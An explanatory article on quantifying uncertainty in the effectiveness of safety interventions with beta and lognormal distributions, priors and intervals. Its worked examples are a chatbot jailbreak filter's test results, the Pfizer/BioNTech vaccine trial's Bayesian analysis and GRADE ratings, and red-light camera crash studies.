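# How uncertain are estimates of a safety intervention's effectiveness? Beta and lognormal distributions, priors and intervals

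## What a distribution says that a single effectiveness figure does not

A safety intervention is anything used to make a harm rarer or smaller, such as a vaccine, pressure valve, content filter or research programme. Its effectiveness is the share of the harm that it removes. People who pay for an intervention or rely on it usually get a single percentage for its effectiveness. This percentage is a point estimate, which doesn't show how far off it may be. A probability distribution shows this uncertainty by spreading belief over all the values that the effectiveness could have. The beta distribution is often used for quantities between 0 and 1, such as the share of attacks that a filter stops, and the lognormal distribution for positive quantities with no upper limit, such as accidents per year.

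Suppose developers build a filter meant to block attempts to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot. They send it 50 attacks and it blocks 47, so the point estimate of its blocking rate is 47/50, or 94%.

Whether the effectiveness is also 94% depends on how many of the attacks would have succeeded without the filter. Effectiveness equals 1 minus the risk ratio, which is the harm rate with the intervention divided by the rate without it. If all 50 attacks would have succeeded without the filter, the risk ratio is 3/50 divided by 50/50, or 0.06, and the effectiveness is 94%. If only 10 would have succeeded, because the chatbot refuses most of them on its own, the risk ratio is 3/50 divided by 10/50, or 0.3, and the effectiveness is 70%. A risk ratio of 1 means that the intervention has no effect, and a ratio above 1 means that it increases harm, which makes the effectiveness negative.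 For now, we assume that every attack succeeds unless the filter stops it.

### Three reasons why the 94% may be wrong

Fifty attacks are a small sample. A filter that blocks 90% of attacks in the long run would still stop 47 or more out of 50 in about a quarter of such tests, and one that blocks 97% would let three or more through in about a fifth of them. The observed failure rate of 6% is therefore quite compatible with a true rate of either 3% or 10%. Sampling uncertainty of this sort is the only kind that more of the same tests would reliably reduce.

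The filter may also perform differently in different settings. It may stop 97% of attacks in English and 80% in a language that its training data barely covered, or work well on short questions and badly on long documents. There is then a spread of blocking rates rather than a single one to estimate, and someone who installs the filter in a new setting could get any of them. Testing five thousand more attacks in English would make the estimate of the English rate more precise but provide almost no information about the others.

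There is also doubt about the model, meaning the assumptions that turn 47 and 3 into an estimate. The program that scored the test may have counted some leaks as refusals. Real attackers learn about the filter and change their wording. The 50 attacks may be ten rewordings each of five originals, in which case they are worth fewer than 50 independent tests, perhaps not many more than five. A calculation that starts from the two counts relies on the scoring being correct and the attacks being independent, so its result cannot include the chance that either assumption is wrong. The analyst has to widen the distribution by judgement or state the doubt separately.

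### The beta distribution and how data change it

A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, both above zero, and the notation is Beta(a, b). Its density at a value x between 0 and 1 is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1). Large a pulls the distribution towards 1 and large b pulls it towards 0. The two formulas that matter most in practice are these:

- mean = a / (a + b)
- variance = ab / ((a + b)² × (a + b + 1))

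The beta owes its popularity to one convenient property. Suppose an analyst holds Beta(a, b) as the prior, the distribution for the blocking rate before any data, and then sees s successes and f failures in independent trials. If the true rate is x, the probability of that record is proportional to x^s × (1−x)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, and the exponents simply add up:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

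The result is the posterior, the distribution updated with the data. It belongs to the same family as the prior, so updating takes two additions and no numerical integration. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate.

Because the rule adds 1 to a for each success and 1 to b for each failure, an analyst can treat a + b as the number of trials to which the distribution's certainty is equivalent, called its pseudo-observations. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 90%, but the first is equivalent to 10 trials and the second to 100. The central 90% of Beta(9, 1) runs from 72% to 99%, and that of Beta(90, 10) from 85% to 94%. An expert who estimates only "90%" could mean either distribution, and one way to find out is to ask her how many trials her opinion is worth.

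An analyst who wants to bring in no opinion about the filter might start from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives equal density to every rate from 0 to 1. After 47 blocks and three failures, the posterior is Beta(48, 4). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on error bars for language model tests, recommends this calculation as one of two simple options for small sets of independent test questions.

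Beta(48, 4) peaks at 94%, the same as the point estimate. Its mean is lower, 48/52 or 92.3%, because the distribution has a longer tail toward low values. This mean follows a formula Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century, which says that after s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The standard deviation is 3.7 percentage points, and 90% of the probability lies between about 85.5% and 97.3%. If the developers had run 500 attacks and 470 had been blocked, the point estimate would still be 94%, but the 90% range would be only 92.0% to 95.5%.

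The width of the distribution matters when someone has to make a decision. Suppose the company will deploy the filter only if it stops at least 90% of attacks. The point estimate is comfortably above 90%. But under Beta(48, 4), the probability that the filter meets the standard is 76%, so if the company relies on the point estimate, there is about a one in four chance that it deploys a filter that falls short.

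Using a single figure distorts forecasts more. An analyst who takes the blocking rate to be exactly 94% computes a 0.9% probability that eight or more of the next 50 attacks get through. Averaging over all the rates in Beta(48, 4), weighted by their posterior probability, gives 9.4%. The first result is lower because it leaves out the possibility that the filter is somewhat worse than it looked, which accounts for most of the probability of a bad outcome.

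So far the beta has described only uncertainty from limited data, but it can also describe variation between settings. Bowyer and colleagues use it this way for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Each group has its own success rate, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1−θ)), where θ is the overall rate and a higher d makes the groups more alike. With θ at 94% and d at 200, the groups' rates have a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. With d at 20, it is 5.2 points, more than the 3.7 points of uncertainty left after the 50 tests. That 5.2-point spread would remain in a prediction of how the filter does in a new setting even if θ were known exactly.

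### Choosing a prior when nothing has failed

With 47 blocks and 3 failures, the choice between mild priors barely matters. It matters a good deal when a test produces no failures, which is common for safeguards that work. Suppose a different filter stops all 100 attacks it faces. The point estimate of its failure rate is zero, which is not credible, so it is more useful to estimate how high the rate could still be.

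The uniform prior on the failure rate, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates alike, but it is neutral only on that scale. An analyst who spread belief evenly over the odds (the failure rate divided by the success rate) would end up with a different prior for the same filter. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that leads to the same beliefs whichever scale the analyst starts from. For a probability, his rule gives Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, whose density climbs steeply near 0 and 1. It gives failure rates below 1% a 6.4% chance, compared with a 1% chance under the uniform prior.

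Beta(1, 99) is an informative prior, meaning that it expresses specific beliefs about the case at hand. It has a mean failure rate of 1% and the weight of 100 pseudo-observations. An analyst might choose this prior after seeing how similar filters performed elsewhere.

| Prior on the failure rate | Pseudo-observations | 95% upper bound before testing | After 100 trials, no failures | After 1,000 trials, no failures |
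|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 95% | 2.9% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 99.4% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 99) | 100 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.27% |

The failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the upper bound. After the same 100 trials without a failure, this bound differs by a factor of two between the top and bottom rows of the table. The bound from the uniform prior is close to the one given by the rule of three, a rule of thumb from classical statistics that sets the bound at 3/n after n trials without a failure.

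In the column before testing, Beta(1, 99) already puts the bound at 3.0%. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), reaches about the same bound after 100 clean trials, which turn it into Beta(1, 101). Anyone who starts from Beta(1, 99) and reports "below 1.5%" has therefore taken about half of the evidence from the tests and half from the earlier opinion. That can be reasonable if the opinion rests on good data from similar filters, but a reader who sees only the 1.5% has no way to tell.

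Some disagreements between priors also persist as data accumulate. The informative prior's effect fades, and after 1,000 trials without a failure it gives nearly the same bound as the uniform prior. But the uniform bound stays about one and a half times the Jeffreys bound however long the run without failures lasts, because these trials don't change the parameter that counts failures, which remains at 1 under the uniform prior and 0.5 under Jeffreys. Since neither prior has a decisive claim to be the neutral one, it is best to give the bound under both, or at least to name the prior used.

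A strong prior can hide a real problem if it is wrong. Applying Beta(1, 99) to the original filter, which had 3 failures in 50 tests, gives a posterior of Beta(4, 146), with a mean failure rate of 2.7%. The analyst is then 95% sure that the failure rate is below 5.1%, even though the observed rate was 6%, because the prior's 100 pseudo-observations outweigh the 50 real ones. This conclusion is right if the earlier filters were comparable and the three failures were bad luck, but if the new attacks were harder than the old ones, the prior has hidden evidence that the filter fails more often against them.

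### The lognormal distribution and its error factor

Many quantities in a risk estimate, such as the number of attacks per year or the cost of a breach, can exceed 1. Analysts often model these with a lognormal distribution, which describes a positive quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve.

A lognormal distribution is defined by its median and a measure of its spread. Risk analysts commonly measure the spread with the error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. If the median is 2 attacks per year and the error factor is 5, the 95th percentile is 10 per year. The distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the 5th percentile is the median divided by the error factor, or 0.4 per year. The 90% interval is therefore 0.4 to 10 attacks per year. If σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm, the error factor equals exp(1.645σ),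 because 95% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean.

Analysts use the lognormal distribution for yearly harm because they rarely observe that harm directly and instead estimate it by multiplying the number of attacks per year by the share that reach the system and the share that get past the filter. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of how each is distributed, provided that no single one dominates. So the logarithm of the product tends towards a normal distribution, and the product itself towards a lognormal. With only three factors the approximation may be rough, but the product is exactly lognormal if each factor is.

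Uncertainty grows along such a chain, but if the factors are independent, some of the errors cancel. Three independent lognormal factors with an error factor of 3 each give a product with an error factor of 6.7. The error factor would be 27 if a single mistaken assumption pushed all three in the same direction. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which matters most in long chains of guesses, such as those behind rankings of work against existential risk from AI.

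The mean of a lognormal always exceeds its median. Values ten times the median and one-tenth of it are equally far from the median on the logarithmic scale, but the higher value is much farther away on the ordinary scale. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the middle value on the logarithmic scale is 10 but the average is 50.5. For a lognormal, the mean equals the median times exp(σ²/2). The mean is 1.25 times the median for an error factor of 3, 2.7 times for 10, 8.5 times for 30, and about 50 times for 100.

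Comparisons of costs and benefits should use the expected harm, which is a mean. An analyst who multiplies "best guesses" has in effect computed a median, which may be far below the expected harm. But the mean of a very wide lognormal is also unreliable, because it depends on a thin upper tail that nobody has observed, and a modest change in the error factor can multiply it. Once the error factor passes about 220, the mean lies above the 95th percentile, so the quantity has less than a 5% chance of reaching its "expected" value. At that point it is better to report the median and the interval beside the mean.

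The lognormal also has a defect when the quantity is a probability, because it allows values above 1. If a failure probability has a median of 0.1 and an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is exactly 1, so 5% of the distribution lies above 1. The mean is 0.27. Discarding everything above 1 and rescaling the rest lowers the mean to 0.17, while counting those values as exactly 1 lowers it to 0.21. The estimated chance of failure therefore depends on a choice among three treatments that no evidence supports.

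The defect matters for weak safeguards, which have high failure rates, but is harmless when the probability of failure is small. With a median of 0.01 and the same error factor, only about 0.05% of the mass lies above 1, and with a median of 0.001 the share above 1 is negligible.

### Matching the distribution to the quantity

The range of possible values is a good first guide to which distribution to use. A probability or a share lies between 0 and 1, which suits a beta distribution. A frequency, a cost or a number of casualties can be any positive amount, which suits a lognormal. One safety study may need both. *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US nuclear regulator, covers, among other things, how often accident-starting events occur, how often components are unavailable, and how likely operators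 are to fail to recover equipment. An event frequency can exceed one per year, but neither an unavailability, which is a share of time, nor the probability that a recovery fails can exceed 1. Analysts put a distribution on each quantity so that they can carry all of them through a model of the plant and show the uncertainty in the final risk estimate.

Effectiveness is usually quoted as a percentage, but unlike a share it can fall below zero, although it cannot exceed 100%. A new alarm may distract operators, and a filter may teach attackers which wordings to avoid. A beta distribution placed directly on effectiveness gives such harmful outcomes zero probability. No data can then raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. The remedy is to give zero probability only to what is logically impossible. The statistician Dennis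 Lindley named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

A lognormal distribution on the risk ratio allows for harm, because the ratio can take any positive value and values above 1 mean the intervention increases risk. If the filter's developers also ran 50 attacks against the bare chatbot and 10 succeeded, compared with 3 out of 50 with the filter, the estimated risk ratio is 0.3, for an effectiveness of 70%. A standard approximation treats the logarithm of the ratio as normal, with a variance of 1/3 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50, or 0.39, calculated from the four counts. The standard deviation is 0.63 and the error factor is 2.8, so the 90% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.84 for the risk ratio and from 16% to 89% for effectiveness. If the analyst had no prior leaning about the size of the ratio, there is about a 3% chance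 that the filter makes things worse. The approximation is rough because so few attacks succeeded.

This range is far wider than the earlier one of 85.5% to 97.3%, although the filter and its 47 blocks are the same. The earlier range was for the share of attacks the filter blocks, which equals its effectiveness only if every attack would otherwise succeed. Dropping that assumption widens the range because we must also estimate the success rate without the filter, here from only ten successes. Claims such as "our safeguard is 94% effective" often rest on a blocking rate alone.

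A beta is still useful in such a comparison. The analyst can put one on the success rate with the filter and another on the rate without it, then calculate the ratio, which allows for the possibility that the filter does harm. Putting a beta directly on effectiveness can also make sense where the mechanism rules out harm, as with a valve that can only stay shut or open. The analyst should then state that harm is ruled out, because this is a claim about the world that the shape of the curve does not justify.

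### Intervals, levels and labels

The range from 85.5% to 97.3% is a 90% credible interval, meaning that it contains 90% of the posterior probability. Given a uniform prior and 50 independent attacks, there is a 90% probability that the blocking rate lies in this range. Most people want this kind of statement, but it requires a prior.

A confidence interval uses no prior. It comes from a procedure that would cover the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. For 47 blocks out of 50, a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives a 90% confidence interval of 85.9% to 97.6%. If many teams each tested a filter with 50 attacks and applied Wilson's formula, about 90% of their intervals would contain the true rate of the filter they tested. Strictly, we can't infer from this the probability that any particular interval contains the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues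 note that people commonly read confidence intervals as though they were credible intervals. The mistake matters little here because the two intervals nearly coincide. It matters more when data are scarce or when there is strong earlier knowledge that the confidence interval leaves out.

The 90% attached to both ranges is the nominal level, a target that a method can miss. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, gives a 95% interval of 87.4% to 100.6% for the filter, although a rate above 100% is impossible. After a test without failures, it gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues compared several methods on simulated AI tests with 100 questions, and the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

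Raising the nominal level widens an interval without improving the evidence, so reviewers often add a confidence label, which is a word, grade or star rating for the quality of the evidence. An outside reviewer might accept the arithmetic behind "85.5% to 97.3%" and still label the evidence "low", because the developers wrote the attacks themselves and tested only in English. The calculation could not include these doubts about the settings and the model. A narrower interval can also come from weaker evidence. For example, 5,000 attacks from one careless script would give a narrower interval than 50 attacks by skilled outsiders, but would deserve a lower grade.

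In everyday language, "We are 90% confident that the filter works" may refer to a nominal level, a posterior probability or somebody's general impression of the tests. A usable claim states them separately: "The filter blocked 47 of 50 attacks. With a uniform prior, the 90% credible interval for its blocking rate is 85.5% to 97.3%. The quality of the evidence is low because the developers chose the attacks."

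## A vaccine trial with a beta prior: Pfizer and BioNTech, 2020

A large randomised trial gives unusually good evidence on effectiveness, because its comparison group shows how much harm would have occurred without the intervention. In 2020 the US drug company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech ran such a trial of their COVID-19 vaccine, BNT162b2. According to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (2020), 43,448 people were injected, half with the vaccine and half with a placebo. The main outcome was COVID-19 with symptoms and a positive test, starting at least seven days after the second dose. There were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

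The published vaccine efficacy (VE) was 95%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. VE is a vaccine's effectiveness as measured in a trial. The interval came from a beta distribution, but Pfizer's statisticians did not place that distribution on VE itself, which can fall below zero.

### A prior on the share of cases

They placed it on the share of all cases that occur in the vaccine group, here called t. Suppose people in the placebo group fall ill at some rate, and vaccinated people at (1 − VE) times that rate. If both groups are the same size and researchers follow them for the same time, the expected cases stand in the proportion (1 − VE) to 1. The vaccine group's share is therefore

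t = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE).

The rate of illness in the placebo group cancels out, so the analysts don't need to estimate how fast the epidemic was spreading. If efficacy is 90%, one case in 11 is expected in the vaccine group, and if it is 50%, one in three. This share, t, is one half if the vaccine does nothing and two thirds if it doubles the risk. Every possible efficacy corresponds to a value of t between 0 and 1, so a beta distribution on t allows for a harmful vaccine, which a beta placed directly on effectiveness does not. Each case then counts as one trial with two outcomes, vaccine group or placebo group, and the usual updating rule applies.

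Follow-up in the two groups was almost equal, at 2,214 person-years for the vaccine and 2,222 for the placebo. *Covid 19 vaccine efficacy*, an online worked example, corrects for the difference with VE = 1 − t / (r(1 − t)), where r is the ratio of vaccine to placebo follow-up, here 0.996.

The prior was Beta(0.700102, 1). Its mean is t = 0.4118, which corresponds to a VE of 30%. According to the trial protocol, as quoted in the blog post *A look at Biontech/Pfizer's Bayesian analysis of their Covid-19 vaccine trial* (2020), this "can be considered pessimistic".

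The statistician Stephen Senn (2021) guesses that the company's analysts first considered the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), whose mean of one half corresponds to a vaccine with no effect. He supposes that they then looked for a prior centred on an efficacy of 30%, because they wanted to show that the efficacy was higher than that. The arithmetic fits this account. With b fixed at 1, a mean of 0.4118 requires a = 0.4118/0.5882, which is 0.700102. The exact share for a VE of 30% is 7/17, or 0.41176…, so without rounding a would have been 0.7. Fixing b at 1 also has a mathematical advantage, because with any smaller b the density would go to infinity as t approaches 1, where all the cases are in the vaccine group.

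The prior is pessimistic compared with what a company might hope for its own product, but it is more favourable to the vaccine than the uniform prior. It gives a 54% chance that the efficacy is above 30%, compared with 41% under the uniform prior, and a 38% chance that the vaccine does harm, compared with 50%.

"Centred at 30%" is also true only on the scale of t. The prior's median efficacy is 41%, and its mean efficacy is minus infinity, because too much probability lies close to t = 1. The central 95% of the prior runs from t = 0.005 to t = 0.964, which corresponds to efficacies from 99.5% down to about −2,600%. At the lower end, vaccinated people would fall ill 27 times as often as unvaccinated people. Nobody at Pfizer can have thought this plausible. The prior includes such values because it is very weak. It has a weight of only 1.7 cases, so a few dozen real cases are enough to rule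 them out.

### The success rule and the result

Before the trial produced any results, the protocol defined success as a high enough posterior probability that the efficacy was above 30%. Pfizer (2020), in its briefing for the FDA's advisers, gives the thresholds as 99.5% at an interim analysis and 98.6% at the final one. The protocol set them so that a vaccine with efficacy of 30% or less would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing across all the planned analyses. The FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*, written for the same meeting, gives the final threshold as 99.5% rather than 98.6%. The discrepancy did not affect the outcome, because the posterior probability was above 99.99%.

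The FDA also expected an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the interval above 30%. This requirement was similar to Pfizer's 98.6% threshold. At the final analysis, a split of 55 vaccine cases to 115 placebo cases would still have passed Pfizer's threshold, with an estimated efficacy of 52%.

The real split was far better than that. At the first interim analysis, only 4 of the 94 cases were in the vaccine group. By the final analysis, there were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives a posterior of Beta(8.700102, 163). The central 95% of this posterior runs from t = 0.023 to t = 0.088. Putting these values into the formula for VE, with the correction for follow-up, gives 97.6% and 90.3%, the ends of the published interval.

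The published efficacy of 95.0% comes directly from the case rates, not from the posterior. There were 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years with the vaccine and 72.9 with the placebo, which gives a risk ratio of 0.0496. The posterior median is slightly lower, at 94.8%, because the prior shifts the estimate towards smaller effects.

We can repeat the calculation with two other priors to see how much the choice matters. The first is uniform. The second, Beta(10, 10), represents a sceptic whose belief is equivalent to having seen 20 earlier cases, split evenly between the groups. Before the trial, this sceptic is 95% sure that the efficacy is between −146% and 59%, and thinks the chance that it exceeds 90% is about two in a million. The table shows posterior medians and 95% credible intervals for the main outcome and for severe disease.

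| Prior on t | Weight in cases | Symptomatic disease, 8 v 162 cases | Severe disease, 1 v 3 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's, Beta(0.700102, 1) | 1.7 | 94.8% (90.3% to 97.6%) | 62% (−125% to 96%) |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 94.7% (90.1% to 97.5%) | 54% (−155% to 94%) |
| Sceptical, Beta(10, 10) | 20 | 89.7% (83.7% to 93.9%) | 15% (−91% to 63%) |

For symptomatic disease, the uniform prior and Pfizer's give practically the same answer. Pfizer also calculated a confidence interval without any prior, 90.0% to 97.9%, which is close to both. Even the sceptic ends up near 90% and would have authorised the vaccine.

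Although the sceptical prior lowers the estimated efficacy by only five percentage points, it roughly doubles the share of the risk that remains after vaccination, from 5.2% under Pfizer's prior to 10.3%. Someone forecasting illness among vaccinated people would therefore expect about twice as many cases. The prior has this much influence because only 8 of the trial's 170 cases were in the vaccine group, fewer than the 10 imaginary cases that the sceptic adds there. When an intervention works very well, even a huge trial has few failures from which to estimate the remaining risk.

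### Severe disease, with four cases

In the same group of participants, there was one case of severe COVID-19 among the vaccinated and three among placebo recipients. Pfizer reported an efficacy of 66.4%, with a credible interval from −124.8% to 96.3%. At the lower end, the vaccine would more than double the risk of severe disease. The probability that the efficacy exceeded 30% was 74.3%, up from 54% under the prior but well short of the 98.6% required for success. Pfizer attributed the shortfall to the small number of cases.

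In the last column of the table, the prior largely determines the answer. The sceptic's interval is the narrowest of the three, but most of its precision comes from the 20 imaginary cases.

Small changes in what counts as a case also move the point estimate a long way:

- Counting severe cases from the first dose onwards gives 1 against 9, for an efficacy of 88.9% (20.1% to 99.7%).
- Counting only the week after the second dose gives 0 against 1. The efficacy is then 100%, with an interval from −3,800% to 100%.

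A headline that week could truthfully have described the vaccine as "100% effective against severe disease" based on one sick person in the placebo group.

Researchers are still studying how wide such intervals need to be. Gasparini (2026), in *New Shorter Small-Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy*, re-examined this trial's methods and asked how much information the recruitment process and follow-up times contain. The resulting method agrees with standard estimates when there are many cases. In simulations, it gave shorter intervals when there were few, because it can use information that simpler methods ignore, although four cases still provide little information.

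The trial nonetheless provided more evidence about severe disease than these four cases. Only people who catch COVID-19 can have a severe case, and the vaccine prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases. For vaccinated people to face the same risk of severe disease as the placebo group, those who still fell ill would have to become severely ill about 20 times as often as placebo recipients who fell ill. This was possible, because some vaccines can make a later infection worse, and the trial's monitors watched for it. But an analyst who thought it unlikely had good reason to start from a more favourable prior for severe disease. Pfizer used the same weak prior for both outcomes, which kept the analysis simple but meant that the interval for severe disease did not account for the connection between them.

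### GRADE: one rating for each outcome

A credible interval covers uncertainty from the number of cases. To judge the rest, medical committees often use GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It rates the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome. The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how to use vaccines, applied it to this one in December 2020. As Gargano (2020), in *Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development, and Evaluation (GRADE)*, explained to the committee, there are four levels:

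- Type 1, high certainty: the raters are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate.
- Type 2, moderate certainty: the true effect is probably close, but may be substantially different.
- Type 3, low certainty: the true effect may be substantially different.
- Type 4, very low certainty: the true effect is likely to be substantially different.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at type 1 and evidence from observational studies at type 3. Raters then consider lowering the rating if flaws in the studies could bias the result, if studies disagree, if the people, treatment or outcomes differ from those of interest (which GRADE calls indirectness), or if the estimate is imprecise. They also consider unpublished studies and a few features that can strengthen the evidence, such as a very large effect.

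| Outcome | Cases, vaccine v placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Rating | Reasons for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic COVID-19 | 8 v 162 | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.10) | Type 1 | None |
| Hospitalisation for COVID-19 | 0 v 5 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.10) | Type 3 | Short follow-up, few cases |
| Death from any cause | 2 v 4 | 0.50 (0.09 to 2.73) | Type 4 | Short follow-up, very few deaths |
| Serious adverse events | 127 v 111 | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.47) | Type 2 | Short follow-up, too few people to catch rare events |
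| Severe short-term reactions | 364 v 85 | 4.27 (3.39 to 5.38) | Type 1 | None |

The committee had no data on infections without symptoms and gave no rating for them, although many people wanted to know whether vaccinated people could still spread the virus.

The committee gave all four certainty ratings to findings about one vaccine, tested mainly in one trial. It rated as "high certainty" both the finding that the vaccine prevents illness and the finding that it quadruples the rate of severe reactions, such as high fever or fatigue that prevents daily activities. The rating describes how well the committee knew the size of an effect, whether the effect was good or bad.

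A GRADE rating also partly repeats information in the interval. The evidence on hospitalisation lost one level because its interval was so wide, which readers could already see from the range of 0.00 to 1.10. It lost another because two months might be too short for serious cases to develop. The second reduction is more informative because the counts of 0 and 5 could not have revealed that problem.

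It can be reasonable to expect an effect even when the direct evidence for it has a low rating. Gargano told the committee that they could infer from the vaccine's efficacy against illness that it would reduce hospitalisations and deaths. For a later review, the committee combined eight observational studies, found an effectiveness against hospitalisation of 94.3% (87.9% to 97.3%), and raised the rating for that outcome to type 2.

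The December slides also list Pfizer's range of 90.3% to 97.6% as a "95% confidence interval", although it is a credible interval. The mislabeling was harmless with 170 cases, but for severe disease it would hide the prior's large effect.

### Waning and new variants

All these figures describe the first months after vaccination, in the places where the trial ran and against the variants circulating there in 2020. The FDA had asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the second dose, which it considered the shortest period that could give some confidence that the protection was not short-lived.

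In its notes on the type 1 rating for symptomatic disease, the committee acknowledged the short follow-up but concluded that longer observation was unlikely to bring the efficacy below 50%, the FDA's minimum for authorisation. This was a sensible basis for authorising the vaccine in an emergency, but it is a weaker claim than the definition of type 1, under which the true effect lies close to the estimate. If efficacy fell from 95% to 60%, it would still be above the FDA's minimum but would no longer be close to the estimate.

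*Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* reports that efficacy declined gradually and averaged 91.3% over six months of follow-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 89.0% to 93.2%. Because that average includes the early months, efficacy must have been below 91.3% towards the end of the period.

The new six-month estimate still lies inside the original interval of 90.3% to 97.6%, but only because that interval was fairly wide. If the 2020 trial had been ten times as large and had recorded 80 cases against 1,620, the credible interval would have been 93.8% to 96.1%, which excludes the six-month estimate. The extra data would have made the estimate for the original months more precise, but using that narrower interval to forecast later months would have been more overconfident.

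The six-month report contained little data on new variants. In South Africa, where the Beta variant was predominant, the estimated efficacy was 100%, with an interval from 53.5% to 100%. The point estimate is higher than the original 95%, but the interval is also compatible with a large loss of protection. The Omicron variant, which spread around the world from late 2021, caused illness in many people who had received two doses. Their protection against symptomatic infection was far below the trial's range.

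The 2020 interval was correct for what the trial was designed to measure. To forecast the vaccine's performance a year later, an analyst would also have needed distributions for how quickly immunity fades and how much the virus changes. The 170 cases contained almost no information about either, so those distributions would have had to come from experience with other vaccines and viruses, or from judgement.

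## Red-light cameras and the rating of road safety evidence

Road engineers rarely have a randomised comparison group like the one in the Pfizer trial. They usually install a safety measure where many crashes have happened, and must then estimate how many crashes would have happened there without it. An error in that estimate can be larger than the sampling uncertainty in the interval.

Red-light cameras, a well-studied example, photograph vehicles that enter a junction after the light has turned red, and the driver may get a fine. They are meant to prevent right-angle crashes, in which a car that runs the light collides with one coming from the side. But drivers who fear a fine may brake sharply at a yellow light, and the car behind may hit them.

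### Crash modification factors and the log scale

Road engineers describe the effect of a measure with a crash modification factor. They multiply the crashes expected at a site without the measure by this factor to get the number expected with it. The factor is a risk ratio, so effectiveness is 1 minus the factor. The web page *Crash Reduction Factors* gives the example of rumble strips along the centre line of a two-lane road. These reduce all crashes by 14% and head-on crashes by 55%, so the factors are 0.86 and 0.45.

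Analysts usually calculate the uncertainty of such a ratio using its logarithm, as in the earlier comparison of a chatbot with and without a filter. They do this because ratios combine by multiplication, and because the resulting interval can extend above 1 but not below zero.

An interval calculated on the plain scale can include impossible values. *CMF / CRF Details*, from the CMF Clearinghouse, a US government database of crash modification factors, lists a Texas estimate of 0.86 for the effect of cameras on rear-end crashes, with a standard error of 0.48. Adding and subtracting two standard errors gives a range from −0.10 to 1.82, but the number of crashes can't be negative. On the log scale, the standard error is about 0.48/0.86, or 0.56, and the 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 2.57.

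The *Highway Safety Manual*, a standard reference for US road engineers, nevertheless calculates the interval on the plain scale, as two standard errors on either side of the estimate, according to the CMF Clearinghouse. This makes little difference when the standard error is small. For example, a factor of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.03 has an interval from 0.69 to 0.81 by either method.

### Fewer right-angle crashes, more rear-end crashes

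The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covered 132 junctions with cameras in seven US cities and counties. For each junction, the researchers estimated how many crashes would have occurred without the camera and compared this with the actual number.

| Crashes | Expected without cameras | Observed | Change (standard error) | Factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
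| Right-angle, all | 1,542 | 1,163 | −24.6% (2.9) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.81) |
| Right-angle, definite injury | 351 | 296 | −15.7% (5.9) | 0.84 (0.73 to 0.97) |
| Rear-end, all | 2,521 | 2,896 | +14.9% (3.0) | 1.15 (1.09 to 1.21) |
| Rear-end, definite injury | 131 | 163 | +24.0% (11.6) | 1.24 (1.03 to 1.49) |

The last column converts the published changes and standard errors into factors, with intervals calculated on the log scale.

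There were 379 fewer right-angle crashes than expected and 375 more rear-end crashes, so the total hardly changed. But right-angle crashes tend to cause worse injuries. When the researchers assigned each crash a cost based on its type and severity, they found that the cameras saved about $39,000 per junction per year. The saving was about $50,000 when they left out crashes that only damaged property, which several of the jurisdictions under-reported.

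A single beta distribution cannot describe the cameras' effectiveness, because it does not extend below zero. Effectiveness against rear-end crashes is about −15%. For the two crash types combined, it is close to zero, so about half of the distribution would have to be negative.

The overall effect of a camera also depends on the mix of crashes at each junction, so allowing negative values would not be enough. With the study's two factors, a camera would reduce crashes by about 11% at a junction with ten expected right-angle crashes and five expected rear-end crashes a year, but increase them by 7% at one with five right-angle and 20 rear-end. McTrans, a traffic software centre at the University of Florida, used similar factors from the *Highway Safety Manual* with a default crash mix and got an increase of 1.2%. An engineer therefore needs a separate lognormal distribution for each type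 of crash, along with the crash mix and crash costs at the site.

A later review gives similar averages. Cohn, Kakar and colleagues (2020), in *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes*, covered 38 studies published up to 2015. Their pooled factors, with 95% intervals, were:

- right-angle crashes: 0.76 (0.65 to 0.90)
- rear-end crashes: 1.19 (1.09 to 1.31)
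- all crashes: 0.98 (0.91 to 1.07)
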